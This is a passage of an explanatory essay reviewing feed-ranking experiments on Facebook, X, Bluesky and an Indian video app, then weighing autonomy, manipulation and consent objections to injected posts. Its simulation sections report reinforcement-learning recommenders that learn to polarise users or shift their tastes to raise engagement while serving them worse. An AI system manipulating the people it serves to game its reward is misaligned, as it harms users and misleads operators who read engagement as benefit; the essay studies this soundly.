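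William Brady's team could build its own feeds because the social network Bluesky lets outsiders do so. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the three versions: one ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly. According to the supplement to the team's paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), the software first gathered posts a user was likely to engage with, then ordered them differently for each group.

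*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in which TipTop, Kalra's name for an Indian app similar to TikTok, replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for 2 million users. TipTop users rarely follow each other, so they mostly saw strangers' posts with or without personalisation.

| Experiment | Platform and time | Participants | Length | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
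| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, autumn 2020 | About 44,000 | 3 months | Mainly order |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Order and sources |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | 1,256 | 7 days, after a 3-day baseline | Order in one trial, added posts in the other |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, September 2024 to February 2025 | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Order in two versions, sources too in three |
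| Northwestern University | Bluesky, around the 2024 election | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Order |
| Kalra | TipTop, India | 8 million, including 6 million controls | Results over 1 month | Personalisation |

### Time spent

Personalisation keeps people on the app for longer. TipTop users who were shown random posts spent 35% less time on it, a drop of about five minutes a day among active Hindi-language users. The number of posts they viewed fell less, by 14%, from 247 a month to 212.

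The chronological feed also substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but some of that time went to rival apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that TikTok use rose by 36% and YouTube use by 20%. On TipTop, the users who had been seeing the most abusive posts cut back the most, and told Kalra they were spending more time on other platforms. If only one company dropped personalisation, it would therefore lose users to companies that kept it.

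On X, turning the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Turning it off lowered the measure by 0.06, which could have been due to chance.

Changing the ranking reduced use much less than switching the algorithm off. Piccardi and colleagues detected no effect on time spent, likes or reposts. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, which suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible at holding people's attention. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use these apps on phones.

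Adding posts can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that put reminder videos into an app's feed. App use was 13% higher at first and then stayed about 5% to 6% higher, and night-time use also rose.

### Content seen

On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed nearly halved the amount of uncivil content people saw but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%.

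The finding on untrustworthy sources is in dispute because Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

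A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures might have mattered. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 10% of the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues found that the share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which would make it 5.9%. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24%, it would have been about 7.8% without them (5.9 ÷ 0.76). The measures would then account for nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. Facebook's ordinary ranking would still show less from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, but the difference would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 4.1.

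The true figure could be higher or lower. About 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election, when the measures probably had little effect. But false claims may have surged after the election, in which case the 24% understates the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Meta has not disclosed when most of the changes took effect.

The algorithm on X strongly favoured popular posts. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that people would see in each tab, and those in the algorithmic For You tab had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in Following. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in For You, compared with 27% in Following. Political activists supplied more of the posts in For You (27%, compared with 22%), as did entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). The algorithm also favoured conservative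 posts, which made up 17.1% of For You and 14.6% of Following, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both (33% and 32%).

On Bluesky, ranking posts by engagement instead of showing the newest first increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% afterwards. Brady's team wrote its own algorithm, so nobody could secretly change it during the study, but it only imitates those large companies use.

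Kalra studied political posts that a classifier scored as abusive, which on TipTop often attacked India's Muslim minority. Random selection gave everyone a similar mix of posts, which reduced the number of abusive posts people saw by 27% on average. Users who had been seeing the most saw 49% fewer, while those who had been seeing the least saw 13 a month instead of 10, so personalisation had been limiting their exposure. People also shared 20% fewer abusive posts, but they were 18% more likely to share one if they saw it. Kalra takes this as a sign that some users went looking for posts the feed no longer showed them.

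### Political attitudes

Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Participants typically rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Three months of chronological posts did not measurably change Facebook or Instagram users' affective polarisation, views on issues, knowledge of the election or whether they voted. Other experiments in the same project with Meta altered the content more directly and also found no measurable change in attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, and none of their eight measures of attitudes changed. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut exposure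 to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The average user had seen little from these sources beforehand, but attitudes did not measurably change even among users who had seen a lot.

Trials that changed how many hostile posts people saw did find an effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues used an AI model to check political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After a week of seeing 91% fewer of them, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did. In the parallel trial, people who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming), but chance is less likely to explain two effects in opposite directions,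 both as predicted, than either effect alone.

Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by an average of 1.5 degrees across the five rankings they tested. The American gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so this reduction would undo roughly two and a half years of the trend. On their broader index, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change.

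Blocking political leaders may have a different effect. In *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues describe a 28-day trial in which people read X through a custom phone app that blocked political leaders for some of them. They report that this group became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less from unreliable sources. But about half of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed could still see the blocked politicians by opening X itself.

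Changing a feed can also affect what people believe about others. Bluesky users with the engagement-ranked feed came to think members of their network were more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

### Why turning X's algorithm off did not undo its effects

Turning on X's algorithm did shift users' political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who moved from the Following tab to For You with people who stayed on Following. After seven weeks, those who had moved were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of these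 attitudes, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The change appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents.

People who moved the other way, from For You to Following, did not become more liberal. A small sample can't explain this, because 3,759 people had started on For You and only 1,206 on Following, the group in which the team found effects.

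Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people followed. Among people who started on the Following tab, 11.7% of those who moved to For You followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off had no such effect, and people kept following the accounts they already followed.

The team then checked what the chronological feed would show each group. The share of posts by conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on For You than for people who had stayed on Following. Suppose X shows Rosa a stranger's political post and she follows its author. The author's next post is connected content, and it will appear in her Following tab even if she never opens For You again. Rosa chose to follow the author, but she made that choice from what the algorithm had shown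 her.

This mechanism is plausible but does not fully explain the asymmetry. Only a few percent of people followed a conservative account because of the experiment, and opinions can persist without new posts. Nobody in the study had the algorithm turned on and then off, so the claim that its effects last depends on comparing two different groups. People who had sought out the Following tab were slightly older and more educated, and perhaps wanted more control. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but the team could not rule out a difference in personality.

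If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the null result on Facebook and Instagram is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people in that study had used a ranked feed for years, so removing it for three months may have been too brief or too late to reveal how it had already affected them.

### Well-being and enjoyment

None of these experiments showed that changing a feed alters well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being over six months. Both teams studied American adults, and those in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, so we can't tell from these results whether feeds harm teenagers.

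Changes to the feed can affect people's mood while they scroll. Piccardi and colleagues put short questions about mood into the feed and found that moving hostile posts down reduced anger by five points on a 100-point scale and sadness by nearly four. Adding hostile posts increased both by similar amounts. In the survey after the experiment, the differences had disappeared.

People do not always enjoy the feeds that researchers consider better for society. Across the five rankings tested by Stray and colleagues, participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. This was mainly due to two rankings, one that added news from reputable outlets and one that replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties. Both brought in posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and the team suggests these may have displaced posts that participants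 valued. The ranking that only reordered posts, moving constructive ones up and toxic ones down, did not make experiences significantly worse, and it reduced polarisation about as much as the added news did.

In an experiment by Brady's team on Bluesky, people whose feed gave less prominence to extreme users enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-ranked feed. Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have come back as often by choice.

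### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different outcomes. Party loyalty is hard to shift in a few weeks, and neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Guess and colleagues found an effect on it or on affective polarisation. The effects found on X were on views about current events, which people may hold less firmly. On TipTop, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes, but the survey could only rule out changes of about five percentage points or more, and some of the effects on X were about that size.

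How precisely a trial targets harmful posts probably matters more than how long it lasts. The Facebook trial found no change in polarisation over three months, while Piccardi and colleagues found a change after one week. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts, but it also removes many other posts and shows more from untrustworthy sources, so its effects may partly cancel out. Length still matters for judging whether an effect lasts. The one-week effect might have faded, but Stray and colleagues found a similar effect among people who had used the altered feeds for months.

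Platforms also differ in how political they are and in what their owners promote. The X results come from the summer of 2023, and X has since replaced the software. Any experiment on a live feed can go out of date, and companies can change their algorithms even during a study. Researchers can work without a company's cooperation, but they are then usually limited to smaller samples and desktop computers. Michael Wagner, the appointed observer of the Meta project, called its studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

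Volunteers may also differ from typical users. In a related Facebook experiment that removed reshared posts, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and according to Iyer, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Kalra avoided this problem because TipTop's users had consented only through its terms of service, but that creates an ethical problem.

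None of these trials removed only injected posts while leaving the rest of the feed alone, so the X experiment can't show whether opinions moved because the algorithm brought in strangers' posts or because it reordered everyone's posts. Removing reshares took out many posts by accounts that users had not chosen, but also reshares by followed Pages and groups. It reduced time on Facebook by about 5% and did not change polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads, which also arrive without a request, for six weeks in 2020 had no detectable effects. Ads are a small part of a feed, though, and strangers' posts have become much more common since.

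### One feed changes and the others stay the same

If researchers give Rosa a chronological feed, her schoolmate still has a ranked one. The schoolmate sees an infuriating post the software picked and shares it, which puts it in Rosa's feed too. Publishers also keep writing for the ranked feeds that nearly everyone else has. Milli and colleagues point out that a trial like the one on Facebook can't detect whether ranking changes attitudes by changing what people post.

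These indirect effects could be larger than the direct ones. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because less polarised users would share fewer polarising posts and creators would adapt to what the rankings promote. But creators can also adapt in unwelcome ways. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first, so if everyone had one, publishers would have a reason to post constantly.

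*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate what would happen if everyone on X had a chronological feed. In these estimates, the debate became less segregated, but only when the model covered the whole network. The model also assumes that people would view as many posts as before, although chronological feeds substantially reduced use of Facebook and Instagram.

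To test such effects on real people, researchers need to change the feed for whole groups who influence one another. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register planned trials, lists one for a trending-news feed on Bluesky. It would assign users to nine "worlds" with three ranking rules, and the readers in each world would influence what that world's feed showed next. If worlds with the same rule promoted different publishers, early luck would explain part of who becomes popular. The trial would show how readers' reactions build on one another, but not how publishers would adapt to each rule, because they would be writing for all nine worlds at once.

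## Does injected content violate users' autonomy?

Autonomy is self-government. Philosophers mostly agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten it but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), disagree about why. An evening of scrolling through a feed can therefore count as self-governed on one account of autonomy and not on another.

On Harry Frankfurt's account, people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Rosa may want to watch another video (a first-order desire) and also wish that she didn't want to (a second-order desire). If she keeps watching, she is acting on a desire she rejects, so she isn't governing herself. If she is happy to want another video, she is governing herself, even if she couldn't stop. Strict versions of this account imply that an addict who doesn't object to being addicted is autonomous. Gerald Dworkin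 defended a similar view but also required that people's reflection on their desires be their own and not the product of manipulation.

On another account, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Suppose Rosa would put her phone down if she smelled burning, but not because she was bored, had to get up early or had promised to ring her sister. Her motives would then respond to few of her reasons to stop, and her autonomy would be in doubt even if she felt content.

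Relational accounts of autonomy emphasise what other people do to us. To form their own point of view, people need some self-respect and some trust in their own judgement, and others can take these away. On this view, if a feed led a teenager to believe her opinions were worthless, it would damage her autonomy even if she still chose every video herself.

None of these accounts requires freedom from influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everything people do is partly a response to circumstances they didn't control. A critic of injected content therefore has to show that it is the wrong kind of influence. Critics make at least four separate complaints, which people often treat as one.

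### Nobody asked for these posts

The simplest complaint is about permission:

1. Users are entitled to decide whose posts appear in their own feeds.
2. Injected posts appear there although the user chose neither the post nor its author.
3. So a company that injects posts takes a decision that belongs to its users.

The usual reply is that newspapers and broadcasters also choose for their audience. Radio listeners don't request each song, and a newspaper that printed only what readers had asked for could report hardly any news. When people pick a newspaper, they leave the choice of articles to its editor. Opening TikTok is a similar decision, since its main feed has never depended on whom people follow.

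This reply works less well for Facebook and Instagram. Many users spent years building lists of friends and followed accounts when those lists determined what they saw, and the companies later changed what the lists did. Newspaper readers also see the same pages as each other, so they can compare notes and complain about the editor. Rosa can't compare notes in this way because nobody else sees the same feed.

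Junk mail may be a better comparison. It arrives in the same letterbox as letters from family, and people resent it, but few would say it stops them from governing their own lives. Someone can have a claim to control part of their life, such as their letterbox, and lose some of that control without losing the capacity to decide for themselves. Similarly, a stranger's post may appear in Rosa's feed without her permission, but if she scrolls past it in a second, she still governs her own life.

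The argument's weak point is therefore its first premise. Rosa built the list of accounts, but Meta built the app and pays to run it, so it isn't obvious that the feed is hers to control. Her claim is strongest where the company encouraged her to think of the feed as hers to control.

### Hidden influence and manipulation

A more serious charge is that the software which selects posts manipulates people:

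1. To influence people by hidden means that exploit weaknesses in how they make decisions is to manipulate them.
2. Feeds influence users by means they can't see, and exploit such weaknesses.
3. So feeds manipulate their users, which undermines their autonomy.

The first premise follows *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which argues that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. An influence is hidden, in the paper's sense, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Manipulation is hidden, unlike persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and coercion, which relies on the victim understanding the threat.

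One of their examples is a leaked Facebook strategy document, according to which the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could use this information to reach a teenager at a low moment, and the teenager would not know why the ad had appeared then. Facebook has denied that it targeted ads in this way.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung is more concerned with how precisely software can adjust its influence. A "nudge", as the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein define it, predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or much altering the financial incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares speed humps, which slow down every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route to an individual driver and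 recalculates it if the driver ignores a turning.

Yeung calls the second kind of influence a "hypernudge". It adjusts to what the person does and to trends across the population, and it sends data back to the company for other uses. A feed fits this description well. If Rosa scrolls past three gardening videos, the software can show her something else, and it can do the same for millions of people at once.

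Yeung sets a high standard for autonomous choice, though. The model case is a fully informed person who deliberates rationally and acts on reasons they have identified and endorsed. Hardly anyone chooses a video or a meal this way. If every choice that fell short of this standard counted as a violation of autonomy, menus and shop windows would violate autonomy just as feeds would.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. The father tells her again and again that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He has manipulated her even though she can see exactly what he is doing.

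Klenk first described manipulation as "careless" influence, but later dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan carefully. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls the newer version the "indifference view", on which an influence is manipulative when the influencer didn't choose it in order to reveal reasons. People who share fake news to show which group they belong to are manipulative in this sense even if they don't want anyone to believe a falsehood, because they are indifferent to whether the story gives anyone a good reason to believe anything.

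On this view, ranking by engagement looks manipulative almost by design. A post scores well if Rosa is likely to reply, whether because it taught her something or because it insulted her. Publishing the formula wouldn't help, since the manipulation doesn't depend on secrecy. But the account may count too much as manipulation. A DJ who picks songs to keep people dancing isn't trying to reveal reasons to them either, yet it would be strange to say that the DJ manipulates them.

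Software also has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but manipulation may not require them. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk limits the discussion to influence that isn't accidental, which leaves room for recommender systems. This seems right for feeds, because even if no engineer intends to provoke Rosa in particular, it's no accident that a system that rewards replies finds posts that provoke them.

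The best reply to the complaint is that prediction alone isn't manipulation. A good librarian also predicts what readers will enjoy, and is often right for reasons the readers themselves would give. One way to tell mere prediction from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would still work if users were told why they were seeing a post. Rosa would enjoy the sourdough clip just as much if a label said she was seeing it because she watches baking videos. But she might well decide not to reply to a post if the label said she was seeing it because she usually answers people who insult her.

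This test is incomplete, because the father's guilt trip worked without any secrecy. But it suggests that the complaint is true of only some selections, depending on what the company's formula rewards. The complaint is more convincing against Twitter's 2023 weights, which strongly favoured replies, than it would be against a formula that gave most weight to likes.

### Captured attention

James Williams worked in advertising at Google before he studied philosophy at Oxford. His complaint is about what people fail to do while they are looking at their feeds:

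1. People govern themselves only if they can keep their attention on aims they endorse.
2. Feeds built to maximise engagement draw attention away from those aims.
3. So such feeds make people less able to govern themselves.

Williams writes in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light* that "digital technologies privilege our impulses over our intentions". In his account, people at first don't do what they meant to do that evening, later don't live the lives they want, and in the end may lose some of their capacity to reflect and regulate themselves. In the book that followed, *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams argues that these harms damage the human will itself and should not be dismissed as mere "distractions".

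Allcott and colleagues' experiment with time limits is decent evidence for the short-term harm. The large feed experiments provide little evidence on the claim about reflection, because they mostly measured time, attitudes and mood and did not test whether people became worse at thinking about what they wanted.

The philosopher Étienne Brown uses Frankfurt's account to explain why the problem may be built into feeds. Recommender systems learn mainly from behaviour, which is weak evidence of second-order desires. Suppose someone stops scrolling and a video plays for twelve seconds. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists six possible explanations, including that the viewer enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or wasn't watching because their spouse had started talking. The software may respond to all six by showing more videos like it. Brown adds that pausing on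 a flashy video barely counts as a decision.

Brown concludes that current recommenders push people away from their second-order desires "by design". This goes a bit too far. A system that can't detect what people endorse will still recommend it quite often, because most people endorse many of the things they enjoy. In Kleinberg and colleagues' more careful model of the party host, the harm depends on how strongly a post hooks people and how little they value it.

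One reply is that distraction can be welcome. A nurse who comes home from a night shift and watches dogs on skateboards for half an hour may be doing what they planned. Many of Allcott and colleagues' participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. On Frankfurt's account, these people may have lost no autonomy, even if they behave just like people who are ashamed of the habit.

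So the complaint is true of only some users, but this doesn't entirely excuse the companies. If they know that many people spend longer on their apps than they would like, and still reward whatever keeps people there, they are accepting harm to those users to keep everyone's attention.

### Preferences that the feed helped to create

Companies usually defend injected posts by saying that people like them. The last complaint is aimed at this defence:

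1. A company justifies its selection by pointing out that it satisfies users' preferences.
2. The selection changes those preferences.
3. Satisfying a preference is a poor justification if the selection produced the preference.
4. So users' satisfaction can't show that a feed respects what they want.

The best reply is that all experience changes preferences. People come to like foods, music and other people through exposure, and we don't usually say that a music teacher violated a pupil's autonomy by teaching them to enjoy Bach. Some philosophers hold that our actions aren't our own if causes outside our control fully explain them. On that view, a friend's advice threatens autonomy as much as a feed does, so the view gives no reason to object to feeds in particular.

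A critic therefore needs to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Frankfurt's account offers little help, since on that account a user who fully endorses a new taste is autonomous wherever it came from. Dworkin's requirement is more helpful because it depends on how the person came to endorse the taste. A critic can also separate changes that are side effects from changes that the software produces because they make people easier to satisfy. Two research teams have used simulations to find out when a recommender would learn to cause the second kind.

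### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Both teams studied reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards and learns which series of actions yields the most reward over time. A recommender trained this way can show items that get fewer clicks now if they lead to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for cases where such software changes people's opinions in order to increase engagement.

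They also give a test for whether software has done this. It compares the software with the same software trained in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what people later prefer. If the real software ever recommends something different, it is exploiting its influence over users, even if nobody at the company planned it.

In the simulation, each user received 30 recommendations of political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans also made users more likely to click on posts from their own side each time they saw one from the other side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. This simplified a real finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

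A rough calculation shows why a recommender might exploit the backlash. Suppose each right-wing post raises a strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by four percentage points (this figure is invented). If the software shows 30 left-wing posts and the user clicks on 40% of them, it gets 12 clicks. If it shows eight right-wing posts first, those get about one click, but the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post rises to 72%. The remaining 22 posts, all left-wing, then get about 16 clicks, for a total of nearly 17.

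The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the session to identify their politics and most of the second quarter to show them right-wing posts. In the second half, when these users were more left-wing than before, it mainly showed them left-wing posts. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It gave centrists what they already liked, because it had no way to polarise them in this simulation. The recommender followed the same strategy when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on simulated users who were not in its training.

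Surprisingly, the strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude alternative that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the software kept learning to polarise people when a mostly harmless method was about as good. But it also means that, at least in this simulation, a company could give up the harmful strategy and lose little reward.

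### A simulated recommender that changes tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a gentler process, in which users gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer because liking what is available is more convenient. They also designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, and therefore easier to keep engaged. A recommender could then gain by moving all users towards those tastes.

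The team compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement with the next set of items, with a far-sighted one, which used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer series. Another far-sighted recommender was also penalised for changing people's tastes in ways that the researchers had not classed as safe.

To decide whether a change was safe, Carroll and colleagues scored the items users picked by the tastes users had at that moment, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random. The random feed was a stand-in for how people would have changed naturally, without a recommender pushing them.

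| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes formed with a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest when measured by users' current tastes, which correspond to the engagement a company would see. A company that looked only at engagement would have concluded that it was serving its users better than ever. But what users picked had slightly negative value when measured by their original tastes.

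The penalty largely fixed this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would agree with them. The short-sighted recommender also moved users in the same direction as the far-sighted one, though less strongly, so a company can't rule out the problem just by using software that doesn't plan ahead.

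These simulations show that a recommender can have an incentive to change people and can learn to act on it. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because both teams designed their simulations so that recommendations could change users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where the incentive would have an effect. Real people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to an app. X's published formula, which scores each post by the reactions it is predicted to get, is closer to the short-sighted recommender, although YouTube and Meta have both worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

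A company could still reach the far-sighted result by accident. If it tries many versions of its formula and keeps those that raise use over several months, it may select one that works by changing people's tastes, without anyone realising why it succeeded.

### What has happened on real systems

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Measuring it is difficult because a company can record what people click on but not what they want, and because nobody can observe how the same people's preferences would have developed with a different feed. Partly for this reason, the team used simulated users, whose preferences it could look up.

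Researchers have since found evidence for parts of the process. Recommendations clearly influence what people do, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions. But opinions can shift without benefiting the software. Kalra also detected no difference in political attitudes on TipTop when random posts replaced personalised ones.

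There is also evidence that a recommender can make a temporary change in behaviour last longer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a trial of reminder videos in which the recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and showed some categories of video more and others less. The researchers examined several patterns in the data to check that the lasting rise in use wasn't just due to the videos' novelty or persuasiveness. The platform had meant to do some good, and nobody had set the recommender to prolong the effect.

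None of this work shows that a real recommender changes people because the changed people engage more. To test for this, a company could randomly assign users to a feed optimized for immediate engagement or one optimized for long-term engagement, ask both groups every few months what they wanted to see, and check whether the second group's answers drifted towards whatever was easiest to supply. Companies already run experiments that are long enough, so they probably lack the will to run this one and publish the results.

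### The case for discovery

Strangers' posts can also make people more autonomous. People can choose only among possibilities they know about, and the relatives, old classmates and colleagues they follow may be a poor guide to what is possible. A deaf child in a hearing family, or someone who has lost their faith in a devout town, may benefit most from the posts of a stranger they would never have known to look for.

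Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". Netflix and Spotify aren't social-media feeds, but the same thing can happen on one. House could not have asked for these recommendations, because she did not yet know they would interest her. This is the best argument for injecting posts by default instead of leaving them in a separate tab.

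A possible objection, which the philosopher Casey Doyle has raised about emotion-tracking wristbands, is that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel have given up making up their own minds. Brown replies that House did make up her own mind. She took the recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question and then answered it herself, much as she might have after a frank conversation with a friend.

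But a friend can explain what prompted the remark, while users usually can't find out why a feed showed them a post. In another of Brown's examples, an imaginary woman called Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts meant for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. The software may have picked the posts only because of where she lives, in which case she has changed her life to suppress a trait she never had.

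People can also have more options without governing themselves. A stranger's post that opens up a possibility for Rosa may reach her at midnight, when she had meant to be asleep. A feed that ranks by engagement widens people's horizons only as far as this keeps them engaged. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites research which found that film recommendations became narrower over time, although people who followed them had a good experience. Users may likewise be happy with a feed that gradually narrows what they see.

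Designers can aim for discovery directly. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) discusses three ways: recommending things that are new to the user but still relevant, including a wider range of viewpoints, and adding some randomness so that past behaviour doesn't fully determine the recommendations. All three could bring in strangers' posts. The case for discovery therefore supports some injected content, but it doesn't support choosing that content by predicted engagement.

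### Which complaints depend on strangers' posts?

The complaint about permission is the only one that applies solely to posts from accounts the user didn't choose. Rosa asked for her sister's posts when she followed her, so she can't say they arrive uninvited just because the software has changed their order. She could say that of advertisements, which people have put up with in feeds for much longer than strangers' videos.

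A company can manipulate people using only their friends' posts, by choosing which ones to show them. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions in other people's posts affected what they posted themselves. Yeung describes these feeds as consisting of posts from people's own social networks. Still, software is much more likely to find a post that exploits a particular person's weakness when it can also search strangers' posts.

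Any feed can capture attention, even a chronological one, and so can a busy group chat. But a feed of followed accounts eventually runs out of new posts, which gives people a natural moment to consider whether to continue. Instagram used to mark this moment with a notice. Strangers' posts don't run out, so they make Williams's complaint considerably stronger.

How much a recommender can change users' preferences also depends on which posts it can show. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation could polarise left-wing users only because it could show them right-wing posts. If it had been limited to sources they followed, it would often have had none to show. A ranked feed of friends' posts can still change someone's tastes, for instance by promoting one friend's politics over another's holiday photos, but the user's choice of whom to follow limits how much.

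A remedy for one complaint may therefore do nothing about another. Suppose Facebook kept strangers' posts in Rosa's feed but selected the ones she would endorse on reflection. She would have much less reason to complain of manipulation, lost attention or altered tastes, but she still wouldn't have asked for the posts. If Facebook instead removed strangers' posts and kept ranking by predicted engagement, every post would come from someone she had chosen, but a friend's argumentative post could still rank above her sister's request for a ladder.

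## Have users consented to recommended content?

A company could answer the complaint about permission by showing that users agreed to see strangers' posts. Everyone who opens an account accepts terms that usually let the company change the service later. Whether accepting these terms counts as consent to see those posts depends on what consent requires.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants, and it lets people withdraw consent later. The law applies this test to the use of personal data, not to which posts a feed shows. But much the same conditions apply when patients consent to surgery, so they aren't specific to data and are a reasonable test for feeds.

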